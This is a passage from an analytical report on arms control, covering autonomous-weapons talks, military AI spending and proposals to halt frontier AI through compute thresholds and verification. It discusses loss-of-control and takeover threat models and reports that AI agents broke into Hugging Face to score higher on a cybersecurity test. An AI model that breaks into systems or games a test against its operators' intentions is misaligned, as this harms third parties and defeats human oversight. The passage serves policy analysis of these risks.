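The precision argument is also compatible with most of the proposed restrictions. If AI can recognise tanks better than soldiers can, a rule that lets autonomous weapons target only tanks and similar objects would preserve much of the benefit. The argument conflicts more directly with the ban on targeting people, because the ban would apply even to a system proven better than soldiers at sparing civilians.

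### Evidence from Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Reports disagree on whether anyone has used fully autonomous weapons. Russia has reportedly used fully autonomous drones "to deadly effect" in Ukraine, according to the news agency AFP in The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. IBTimes UK, citing the news agency DPA, reports that experts see no evidence yet of such weapons in use. Activists say drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few instances, but not widely, according to an Associated Press report carried by the US television station WFTV.

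Some of the disagreement may arise because autonomy is hard to observe. On video, a drone that found a tank itself looks the same as one that lost its radio link and flew the last 500 metres to a tank its pilot had marked. To tell them apart, investigators would need the drone's software or mission data, which the army that launched it has little reason to share.

Ukrainian civilians told NPR that they feel "hunted" by drones while shopping or going to school. Their accounts are evidence that drones do great harm, but NPR described the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine as still under human control. If some pilots are deliberately chasing shoppers, a rule requiring a human operator would not protect the victims. Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians, so better enforcement would help more than a new rule on autonomy.

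In Gaza, too, NPR reported AI-assisted weapons that remained under human control. The proposed rules would mostly not cover such systems, because a program that recommends a target to an officer does not attack without human intervention, even if the officer approves every recommendation within seconds. The December draft includes measures against automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons.

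AI's role in the February 2026 attack on a school in Minab, Iran, should count as an allegation until an investigation confirms it. Identifying the force that hit the school would not show whether AI was involved. An AI system might have proposed the building as a target, analysts might have relied on an old map, or a missile might have missed a nearby target. The ruins could look the same in each case, so investigators would need targeting records or testimony from the people who handled them. Even if AI proposed the target, the rules on autonomous weapons would not have covered the strike if an officer approved it, although the existing duty to check targets would have.

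These wars therefore do not show whether AI makes attacks more or less harmful to civilians. Testing this would require comparing attacks with and without AI on similar targets, in similar places and under the same orders. Without such matching, AI-assisted attacks could kill two civilians on average and other attacks four simply because commanders used AI against isolated vehicles and ordinary bombs against buildings in cities. No such test has confirmed Russia's claim that autonomous weapons reduce harm or the ICRC's prediction of frequent misidentification. The ICRC's position depends less on the result, because the limits it proposes on area and time would reduce the damage from errors at any given error rate.

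### The talks from 2021 to November 2026

The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Separate protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a new protocol.

According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations on binding rules at the 2021 review conference. A US proposal for a voluntary code of conduct also won little support. Forty countries were then calling for new law. By September 2026, 76 countries supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority.

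That month the experts finished three years of work with a report they all accepted. It affirms that the law requires human control and judgement, and it includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. The final changes removed references to ethics, to design and development, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. The removal of predictability matters most for reducing harm, because the ICRC's first proposed ban depends on that concept.

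No state has a veto in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. In 2023 the committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, but that text only requested governments' views and a report. Two years later, 156 states supported a text that looked ahead to "future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). On 29 October 2026 the committee went much further and called for negotiations, by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, almost the same result as in 2023. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

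China abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's ambiguity deliberate, since it favours a binding instrument only "when conditions have matured". The United States had neither opposed nor abstained on the 2023 resolution, so its 2026 vote was a clear change. India moved the other way and was no longer among the opponents.

The pressure in Geneva is also weaker than the 163 votes suggest. About 100 countries backed binding rules on a short timetable at the review conference in November, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Voting for a resolution in New York is easy for a government, but in Geneva it may have to oppose an ally in the same room.

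Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The United States had suggested spending five years on a non-binding instrument. On the opening day, 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand. Excélsior had reported earlier that Russia was using procedure to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference.

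The talks ended on 21 November with states agreeing to "develop" an instrument. They chose that word because some delegations objected to "negotiate", the Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Other reports give the verb as "elaborate". The group of experts has two years to develop the instrument and can recommend what legal form it should take, including a binding protocol.

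| Position | Legal force | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC and campaign groups | Binding | One year |
| United States | Non-binding | Five years |
| Russia | No new restrictions; further discussion | No deadline proposed in its September statement |
| Decision of 21 November 2026 | Left open | Two years |

Anews reports that UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the decision a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

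Both reactions are reasonable. The earlier experts had to formulate "elements" of a possible instrument, while the new mandate is to produce the instrument itself by 2028. That is three years sooner than the American timetable would have allowed. But the states that opposed binding rules kept their veto, and the decision does not commit them to accept the experts' recommendations. Armies will also have two more years to buy autonomous weapons and train with them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International, who warned before the conference that governments needed to act before the weapons became "entrenched in military practice".

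### The cluster munitions treaty as an alternative

Some observers and former officers think states should consider leaving the consensus forum, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2007. These weapons scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and bombs that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. The 1980 convention's review conference in 2006 had already shown how requiring consensus could prevent agreement. According to the United Nations record, Austria's delegate, Mr Petritsch, noted with concern that five years of work on mines other than anti-personnel mines had produced no protocol.

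The governments that wanted a ban then organised their own talks, which no single opponent could stop. They began with a declaration in Oslo and met in Lima, Vienna and Wellington before the final negotiations opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008 (Irish Department of Foreign Affairs, *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions*, 2008). The resulting treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions.

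The treaty's members destroyed the stockpiles they had declared, so those bombs can no longer kill anyone. The treaty also gave them a standard to defend. The United States later led an effort to adopt a weaker protocol in the consensus forum. Article 36's *Strong resistance to US-led effort to permit cluster bomb use* reports that 29 states joined a statement against the draft, which they thought would undermine the convention and its relevance to the law of war.

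The treaty changed much less for the largest military powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025, citing national security. This fits Larsen and Smith's judgement that bans have limited effects without the great powers' full backing. The size of the destroyed stockpiles may also overstate the treaty's benefit, since governments that were unlikely to use the weapons had the least reason to keep them.

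A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would have to make up for the absence of the states that matter most. Suppose its members would have caused 10% of the civilian harm from these weapons, and strict rules halve the harm they cause. Total harm would then fall by 5%, so a weak rule that reduced every state's harm by 6% would do slightly more good. The strict treaty would be better only if the weak rule reduced total harm by less than 5%, or if the treaty also influenced states outside it, for example by making arms companies and allies reluctant to cooperate with them.

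South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks outside the convention, because it includes states with very different military capabilities. Panama was more open to alternatives and suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention. Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive. It also sees no need for new restrictions, so its objection may be a sign that a separate process would put some pressure on Russia.

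Autonomous weapons would also be harder to give up for good than cluster munitions. A state needs money and factories to replace cluster bombs it has destroyed, but it may be able to restore autonomous targeting in its drones with a software update, and inspectors would have trouble proving that it had not done so. A treaty's members could therefore return to autonomous weapons much faster than to cluster munitions if a war began, which is when the limits are supposed to protect civilians.

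## The case for spending less on arms

Governments pay for arms every year, whether or not a war comes. World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, or about $352 per person (SIPRI, 2026). It has risen for eleven years in a row. Someone who doubts that treaties can prevent wars may still want rivals to spend less on preparing for them (C in the formula).

### Arming as a costly way to bargain

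States arm partly to get better terms in their disputes, because a stronger army makes the threat of war more convincing. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states could negotiate the same terms without the expense of arming.

Suppose two states equally share $100 billion in income from a disputed sea. An arms race would cost each of them $10 billion and make the first state strong enough to claim 60% of the income, leaving it with $50 billion and its rival with $30 billion. If the rival instead conceded $8 billion at the start and neither armed, the first state would have $58 billion and the rival $42 billion. Both would be better off because they would divide the $20 billion they would otherwise have spent on weapons. Even a government that insists on superiority should prefer to get it through such a concession than through an arms race.

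The first state might, however, take the $8 billion and then arm in secret. In Coe and Vaynman's model, slightly simplified, an agreement can deter this if

(a + d(1 − a)) × S ≥ aG − k

where

- a is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given year,
- d is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded,
- S is the total gain that the agreement creates for both sides,
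- G is what the new weapons would be worth to the cheater, and
- k is the cost of the attempt.

The left side is the most that a cheater can expect to lose from the agreement's collapse, and the right side is what it can expect to gain by cheating. If a = 20%, G = $60 billion and k = $5 billion, the expected gain is $7 billion. An agreement worth $20 billion would then hold if the rival had at least a 19% chance of detecting the attempt. If the agreement were worth only $10 billion, the chance would have to be about 63%. An agreement that saves less therefore needs better monitoring.

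### Brodie's case and Krepon's reply

Bernard Brodie argued in 1976 that an objective of arms control should be worth achieving, consistent with the other objectives, and at least partly achievable. As Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk, Brodie thought that war between the superpowers was already very unlikely and that arms control could do little to change the odds. He also believed that only very small arsenals would make a nuclear war much less destructive. He considered saving money a more realistic objective, and his main example was the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which kept both sides from buying expensive missile defences that did not work well.

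The strength of this argument depends on the risk of war. If a major war would cost $20 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, as assumed earlier, an agreement that cuts that chance by a tenth is worth $20 billion a year, twice as much as one that saves $10 billion a year. If the chance is only 0.1%, cutting it by a tenth is worth $2 billion a year, and Brodie is right to prefer the savings.

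Krepon replies that, apart from the ABM Treaty, the savings were mostly short-lived. Treaties usually set off new spending, partly because presidents needed to win over the Senate and partly because each side paid to exploit loopholes or to counter the other's use of them. The end of the Cold War brought a pause in building, but Russia eventually recovered enough to modernise its nuclear forces. That added momentum to an American plan to spend more than a trillion dollars replacing US missiles, submarines and bombers. Krepon also questions Brodie's low estimate of the risk of war, especially during crises.

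A treaty may have saved money even if new spending followed it, because governments might have spent even more without it. Looking at where the money went helps in judging whether it did.

### Battleships and cruisers after 1922

In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 capital ships, totalling nearly 1.9 million tons. Capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, were the strategic weapons of the time. Thirty of the 66 were American, and 15 of those were still being built.

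The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and stopped most construction of new ones for ten years. US naval spending fell from about $650 million in the 1921 fiscal year to about $330 million in 1923. The treaty caused only part of this drop, since the navy was also still shrinking after the First World War.

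The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit the number of cruisers. The main navies then competed to build cruisers of almost exactly that size. The US Congress authorised eight in 1924 and fifteen more in 1929. No treaty capped the number of heavy cruisers until the London treaty of 1930. The United States also turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, as the Washington treaty permitted.

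Even so, Coe and Vaynman credit the naval treaties with restraining some arms spending for over a decade. Governments spent less on large warships, though other kinds of arming continued and talks on land and air forces produced no limits. Cruisers cost less than battleships, so a navy that built cruisers instead still saved money. The naval agreements collapsed in 1936, after Japan gave notice that it would leave.

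### Launchers and warheads after SALT I

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a five-year agreement in 1972 that froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and capped launchers on submarines at 710 and 950 respectively. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and Coe and Vaynman think this is why the talks succeeded after a similar proposal had failed in 1964. But satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads.

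Both countries put more warheads on each missile. During the 1970s the United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each. This increased the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650 without adding launchers. The 496 Poseidon missiles on American submarines typically carried about ten warheads each, or nearly 5,000 altogether. The Soviet Union later deployed 308 of its heaviest missile, the SS-18, with up to ten warheads each.

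The politics of SALT I also fit Krepon's account. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress in 1972 that his support for the accords depended on funding for new weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Both sides still paid for much larger arsenals after SALT I, although it may have saved them the cost of more silos.

The extra warheads also made a first strike more attractive. If an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo, one missile with ten warheads can destroy five silos, whereas if every missile carries a single warhead, the attacker must use two missiles to destroy one. The United States had begun deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, before SALT I, but the agreement's limit on launchers gave both sides another reason to continue.

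### How substitution reduces the saving

In both cases governments still wanted the advantage that the limited weapon had given them, so they looked for it elsewhere. If a treaty stops them from spending an amount M on one weapon, and they move a share r of it to others, the net saving is

N = M(1 − r)

If M is $10 billion and r is 60%, the treaty saves $4 billion. If the substitutes do the same job less efficiently, r can exceed 100%, and the treaty makes arming more expensive.

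The weapons that are easiest to count are also the easiest to limit, which makes it hard to stop states from substituting other weapons. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and missile silos were visible from space. A treaty that covers only such weapons leaves states free to build more of the less visible ones. A ceiling on the whole military budget would prevent this, but only if outsiders could tell what a government spends. SIPRI estimates that about 79% of Russia's national defence budget in 2025 fell under a classified heading.

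Drones are often a cheaper substitute for other weapons. SIPRI reports that Russia has shifted to buying large numbers of cheaper weapons to limit the cost of its war in Ukraine, and that drones have partly made up for its losses of aircraft and armoured vehicles. A ban on some of these systems could therefore push armies back towards more expensive ones. Suppose a navy can guard a strait with either 100 autonomous boats at $250,000 each or a crewed ship for $100 million. Banning the boats would save it $25 million on autonomous systems but add $100 million to its spending on ships.

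### What armed forces spend on AI

Paul Scharre, a vice president at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI made up roughly 1% of the US defence budget. He cited the figure to dispute that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. He thinks they are competing to adopt the technology, and that the side whose military culture makes better use of it will win.

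The latest budget request allows a rough check. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, asks for $1,450 billion for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. It includes these amounts:

| Item | Request | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing infrastructure | $46.0 billion | 3.2% |
| Other AI, and networks linking forces and weapons | $12.5 billion | 0.9% |
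| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | 3.7% |

AI's share of the request is about 1%, as Scharre says, if the infrastructure is excluded, and 4% if it is included. The infrastructure received no funding in the previous two years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. It is also a multi-year investment, so a single year's share exaggerates it. Spread over five years, the infrastructure would cost $9.2 billion a year and bring AI to about 1.5% of the request.

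These categories are loose. The networks are not all AI, and some of the AI inside aircraft and missiles probably falls under other headings. Many of the systems in the last row have human pilots.

Congress may not provide most of this money. The infrastructure funding and $53.6 billion for drones and drone defences are in a $350 billion package that Republicans would have to pass through reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate. In mid-November 2026 Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it an "open question" whether they had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*. Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

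China's published defence budget has no comparable line for AI. SIPRI estimates China's total military spending in 2025 at $336 billion, compared with $954 billion for the United States. If China spent 1% to 4% of its total on AI, that would be roughly $3 billion to $13 billion, but this is only an illustration.

### Why private investment is not a military saving

Private companies spend far more on AI than armed forces do. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds up the four companies' planned capital spending, much of it on data centres. The $725 billion total is about a quarter of the world's military spending and more than twelve times the Pentagon's entire request for AI and its networks. Some of it pays for things other than frontier AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

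Companies build data centres because they expect to earn the money back from customers, so a cut in this investment should not count as money saved on arms. If a company would have spent $100 billion and earned $120 billion, a treaty that stops the project costs the company $20 billion in lost profit. In the terms used here, that loss is a compliance cost, and C does not change.

Some of the investment may still resemble an arms race. If each company builds mainly to keep up with the others, they might all be better off building less. But a treaty would have to specify which investment is wasteful, and the companies themselves may not know.

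Private data centres also make substitution easier. If a treaty limited the computers an army could own, the army could rent them from a company instead. Its budget for AI infrastructure would fall while its budget for commercial services rose.

### How much an AI agreement could save

Suppose the United States and China agreed to halve their military spending on AI, excluding the new American infrastructure. If China spends the same 0.9% share as the United States, the two spend about $15.4 billion a year, and the agreement would free $7.7 billion. If they moved 60% of that to other weapons, they would save $3.1 billion, or about 0.1% of world military spending. Raising the yearly chance of a $20 trillion war from 1% to 1.02% would add about $4 billion a year in expected costs, which is more than the agreement would save.

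Governments can save more on programmes they have proposed but not yet built. Many of the American ships cancelled in 1922 were still under construction, and military AI may now be at a similar stage. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame, expects an unrestrained AI race to bring "massive financial costs", but gives no estimate. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports a request that would raise funding for one small Pentagon office for autonomous systems from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a single year. If requests like this became normal, an early agreement could save much more than $3 billion a year.

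An agreement on autonomy would still leave much of that spending in place. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion for drones as follows:

- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems,
- $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones,
- $13.5 billion for logistics, such as leased sites and containers,
- $4.5 billion for the software and controls that let machines operate together, and
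- $4.3 billion for personnel, training and related support.

A ban on letting machines choose targets would mainly affect the software. The army could still buy the drones, but it would need more pilots to fly them. The $46 billion for computing would be just as hard to save, because the computers have many uses besides autonomous weapons. To stop the Pentagon from buying them, a treaty would have to limit military computing in general.

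Legislators can also cut this spending without a treaty. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the same Pentagon office, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill adds $3 billion for it, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. If the reconciliation package fails and Congress settles on similar amounts, it will cut the request by around $50 billion without any concession from China.

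Domestic politics can restore the money just as quickly, whereas a treaty would give each government some assurance about its rival's spending as well. But a treaty that only saved a few billion dollars a year would be hard to sustain. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, S would be small, while G could be very large if a government believed that secret progress in AI would win it a war. The agreement would then hold only if cheating were very likely to be detected, and software projects are much harder to detect than battleships.

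## The case for halting dangerous frontier AI

Limits on AI may save little money, but supporters of a halt want them to prevent a catastrophe caused by frontier AI itself (qX in the formula).

Advocates of a halt worry mainly about artificial superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than people at all mental tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explain the danger in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Engineers use an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more until a model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers how the model will act in an unfamiliar situation, so its goals may differ from what its developers intended. A capable enough system might kill people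 to stop them building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

People could also cause a catastrophe on purpose. A small group might use AI to develop a biological weapon. A superintelligence that obeyed every order would give its owners unchecked power, and Scher and colleagues estimate that on the present course there might be only one to ten such owners.

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is some evidence for the first of these fears. OpenAI's agents broke in to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody had given them a hostile goal, and they acted against their operators' intentions. The breach did not show, however, that people would be unable to stop such systems.

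### Why supporters use the tools of arms control

Schelling and Halperin's three aims all concern war between states. A missile threatens the country it is aimed at and usually makes its owner feel safer, but a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten its owner too. A government that believes in this danger therefore has a reason to stop its own companies from building one, even if no rival does the same.

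A pause by one country would not achieve much, however. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no one else did, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, thinks a paused leader would stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests, because a follower has less to copy as the gap closes. Even so, a pause that left other developers free to continue would only delay the danger.

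Supporters therefore need restraint from rivals who do not trust each other, which is the problem arms control was designed to solve. MIRI's draft agreement borrows from the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and from the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections of suspected sites. The agreement would also have to work better than most arms treaties, because if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, even one country building it outside the agreement would mean failure. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a good reputation even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb outside it.

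### What the proposals would limit

Most proposals use compute thresholds, counted in arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate the number in advance, whereas nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. MIRI's draft would

- ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations,
- ban further training of existing models above 10²³ operations,
- require developers to declare any run above 10²² operations and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and
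- leave smaller runs alone.

The ban would start below what some companies were already doing. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach the banned amount of computation. They could pass the declaration threshold in about a week, though, so a cheater could use a group this small to hide a run it should have declared.

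The draft also restricts research, which its supporters admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is too few even to require a declaration. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that companies could still run existing models, and the draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

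The United States and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto, and would aim to have nearly every other country join. It would have no end date. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips first. The members might lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI pursue the goals people intend), experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Scher and colleagues think meeting these conditions could take decades.

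Other proposals would allow much more training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the thresholds in MIRI's draft with those suggested by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre:

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None specified | 10²⁵ operations |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
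| Aguirre | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |

The highest threshold for banning training is a thousand times the lowest, which reflects how little anyone knows about the scale at which training becomes dangerous.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers an agreement between NATO's members and China to cap training compute. It assumes that some countries with much weaker AI industries would stay outside. Most such proposals make the agreement temporary, because a permanent limit would give up AI's benefits. Even a cap below what companies commonly use would not stop progress, since better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models.

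A milder scheme would allow companies to train large models if they declared the training runs and let other countries check them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) examines how states could verify rules on what data centres compute. It concludes that states cannot do this today but probably could after five years of serious effort. It leaves the threshold open, and in principle countries could start with declarations alone and agree on limits later. Such a scheme would forbid nothing at first, so it would need no conditions for lifting a ban.

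### A halt, a slower pace and a warning system

These proposals would give people different amounts of time. Suppose dangerous AI is three years away at the current pace, and learning to control it would take six. An agreement that halved the pace would provide just enough time. A halt would provide as much as needed, if it lasted. A warning system would add time only if governments responded to a warning by slowing down or stopping.

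The US–Chinese incident channel is a warning system of this kind. Harack and colleagues also consider automatic detection of AI emergencies in data centres, but judge that an agreement on this might not be verifiable even after five years of work.

Governments could also prepare for a halt without starting one. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the goal as keeping the ability to impose sufficient restrictions if major governments come to believe the risks are unacceptable. For example, governments could install monitoring equipment in data centres now and decide later whether to limit training. This suits governments that are unsure about the danger, but it only works if they recognise the danger in time.

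A halt would be hard to sustain because computers keep improving while training is frozen, so a cheater could catch up with the frozen frontier faster each year. In Gan's model, an agreement in which both sides also do verified safety research holds for 25.5 months, or 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. Its draft would track both new and old chips and restrict research, which should make the agreement last longer, but these measures would have to extend it from two or three years to several decades.

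### The Manhattan Trap

Even a government that accepts the danger may think it has to race, because otherwise its rival will build superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) answer this in *The Manhattan Trap*, named after the programme that built the first atomic bombs. They start from what supporters of a race already believe: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They then argue that these beliefs make the race self-defeating, for reasons that arise at successive stages:

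- **Before anyone wins**, a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project while it still can.
- **When the system works**, its makers may lose control of it. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, since otherwise rivals would keep up, and a sudden jump leaves little time to develop safeguards.
- **If the makers keep control**, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions as easily as a foreign army. An American victory could end American democracy.

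If winning is this dangerous, each country would rather hold back, provided that its rival does too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the following table, based on Katzke and Futerman's numbers, the first number in each cell is the outcome for the United States and the second is the outcome for China, with higher numbers better:

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
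| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country should do whatever it expects the other to do, so both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes. The same is true of a pledge to keep humans in control when a country would gain little by automating alone.

Supporters of a race tend to see a prisoner's dilemma instead, where racing is better whatever the other side does. Katzke and Futerman give no numbers for this case, but changing the value of racing alone from 2 to 12 is enough to produce it:

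| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries now race and get 1 each, although they could have had 10.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether winning alone is better than a world without superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is not, because of the dangers above, most of which follow from the assumption of a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon rejects that assumption in an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared country's nuclear forces, because nobody could test such an attack and the defender could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, a country gains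 less by winning the race, but its rivals also have less reason to attack and the trap is weaker. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that governments might still act on a mistaken belief in a decisive advantage.

The conclusion also depends on what governments want. A government that was confident it could control superintelligence and wanted to dominate the world might well value winning alone at 12.

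Katzke and Futerman think that even very imperfect verification could prevent a race. In their table, the United States does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that China will too. In a much less reassuring example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If a Chinese success is as bad as losing control, the United States should build, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

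In this example, loss of control is the only danger of racing. If war and the loss of democracy raised the total risk to 40%, a government would need to be only 60% sure that China would comply. So the more dangerous a race is, the less verification an agreement needs, and governments that disagree about the danger will also disagree about how much verification is enough.

### What companies and governments had done by late 2026

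Staff at the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach. More than 1,200 had signed it by the next day, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies endorsed the statement.

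The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A 2025 public statement went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. It had over 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

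In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

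It makes sense that the companies began with evaluators, because a company loses little by having one when its competitors refuse to, while it could lose customers by slowing down alone. Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. This could be true even if their governments face a trust dilemma, because a company can profit from a lead that falls far short of superintelligence. Even so, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing.

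On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). If an auditor discovered a dangerous system and warned others, the company could still continue training it.

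Governments had moved even less towards a limit. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to a dialogue that was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but Trump did not want to slow AI development (Business Today, *Trump Xi meet*).

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without discussing a specific definition, which they would have needed in order to limit it. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but it relies on thresholds in practice because nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition.

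### The dispute over the size of the risk

Some sceptics say the case for a pause rests on "stacked premises", in the words of a summary by the news site Improve the News. For a catastrophe to happen, companies might have to build superintelligence, give it the wrong goals, fail to notice, and then be unable to stop it. If each step has a 50% chance given the steps before it, the overall chance is about 6%, but if each has a 90% chance, it rises to about 66%. Splitting the argument into steps shows where people disagree, but does not by itself show that the risk is small.

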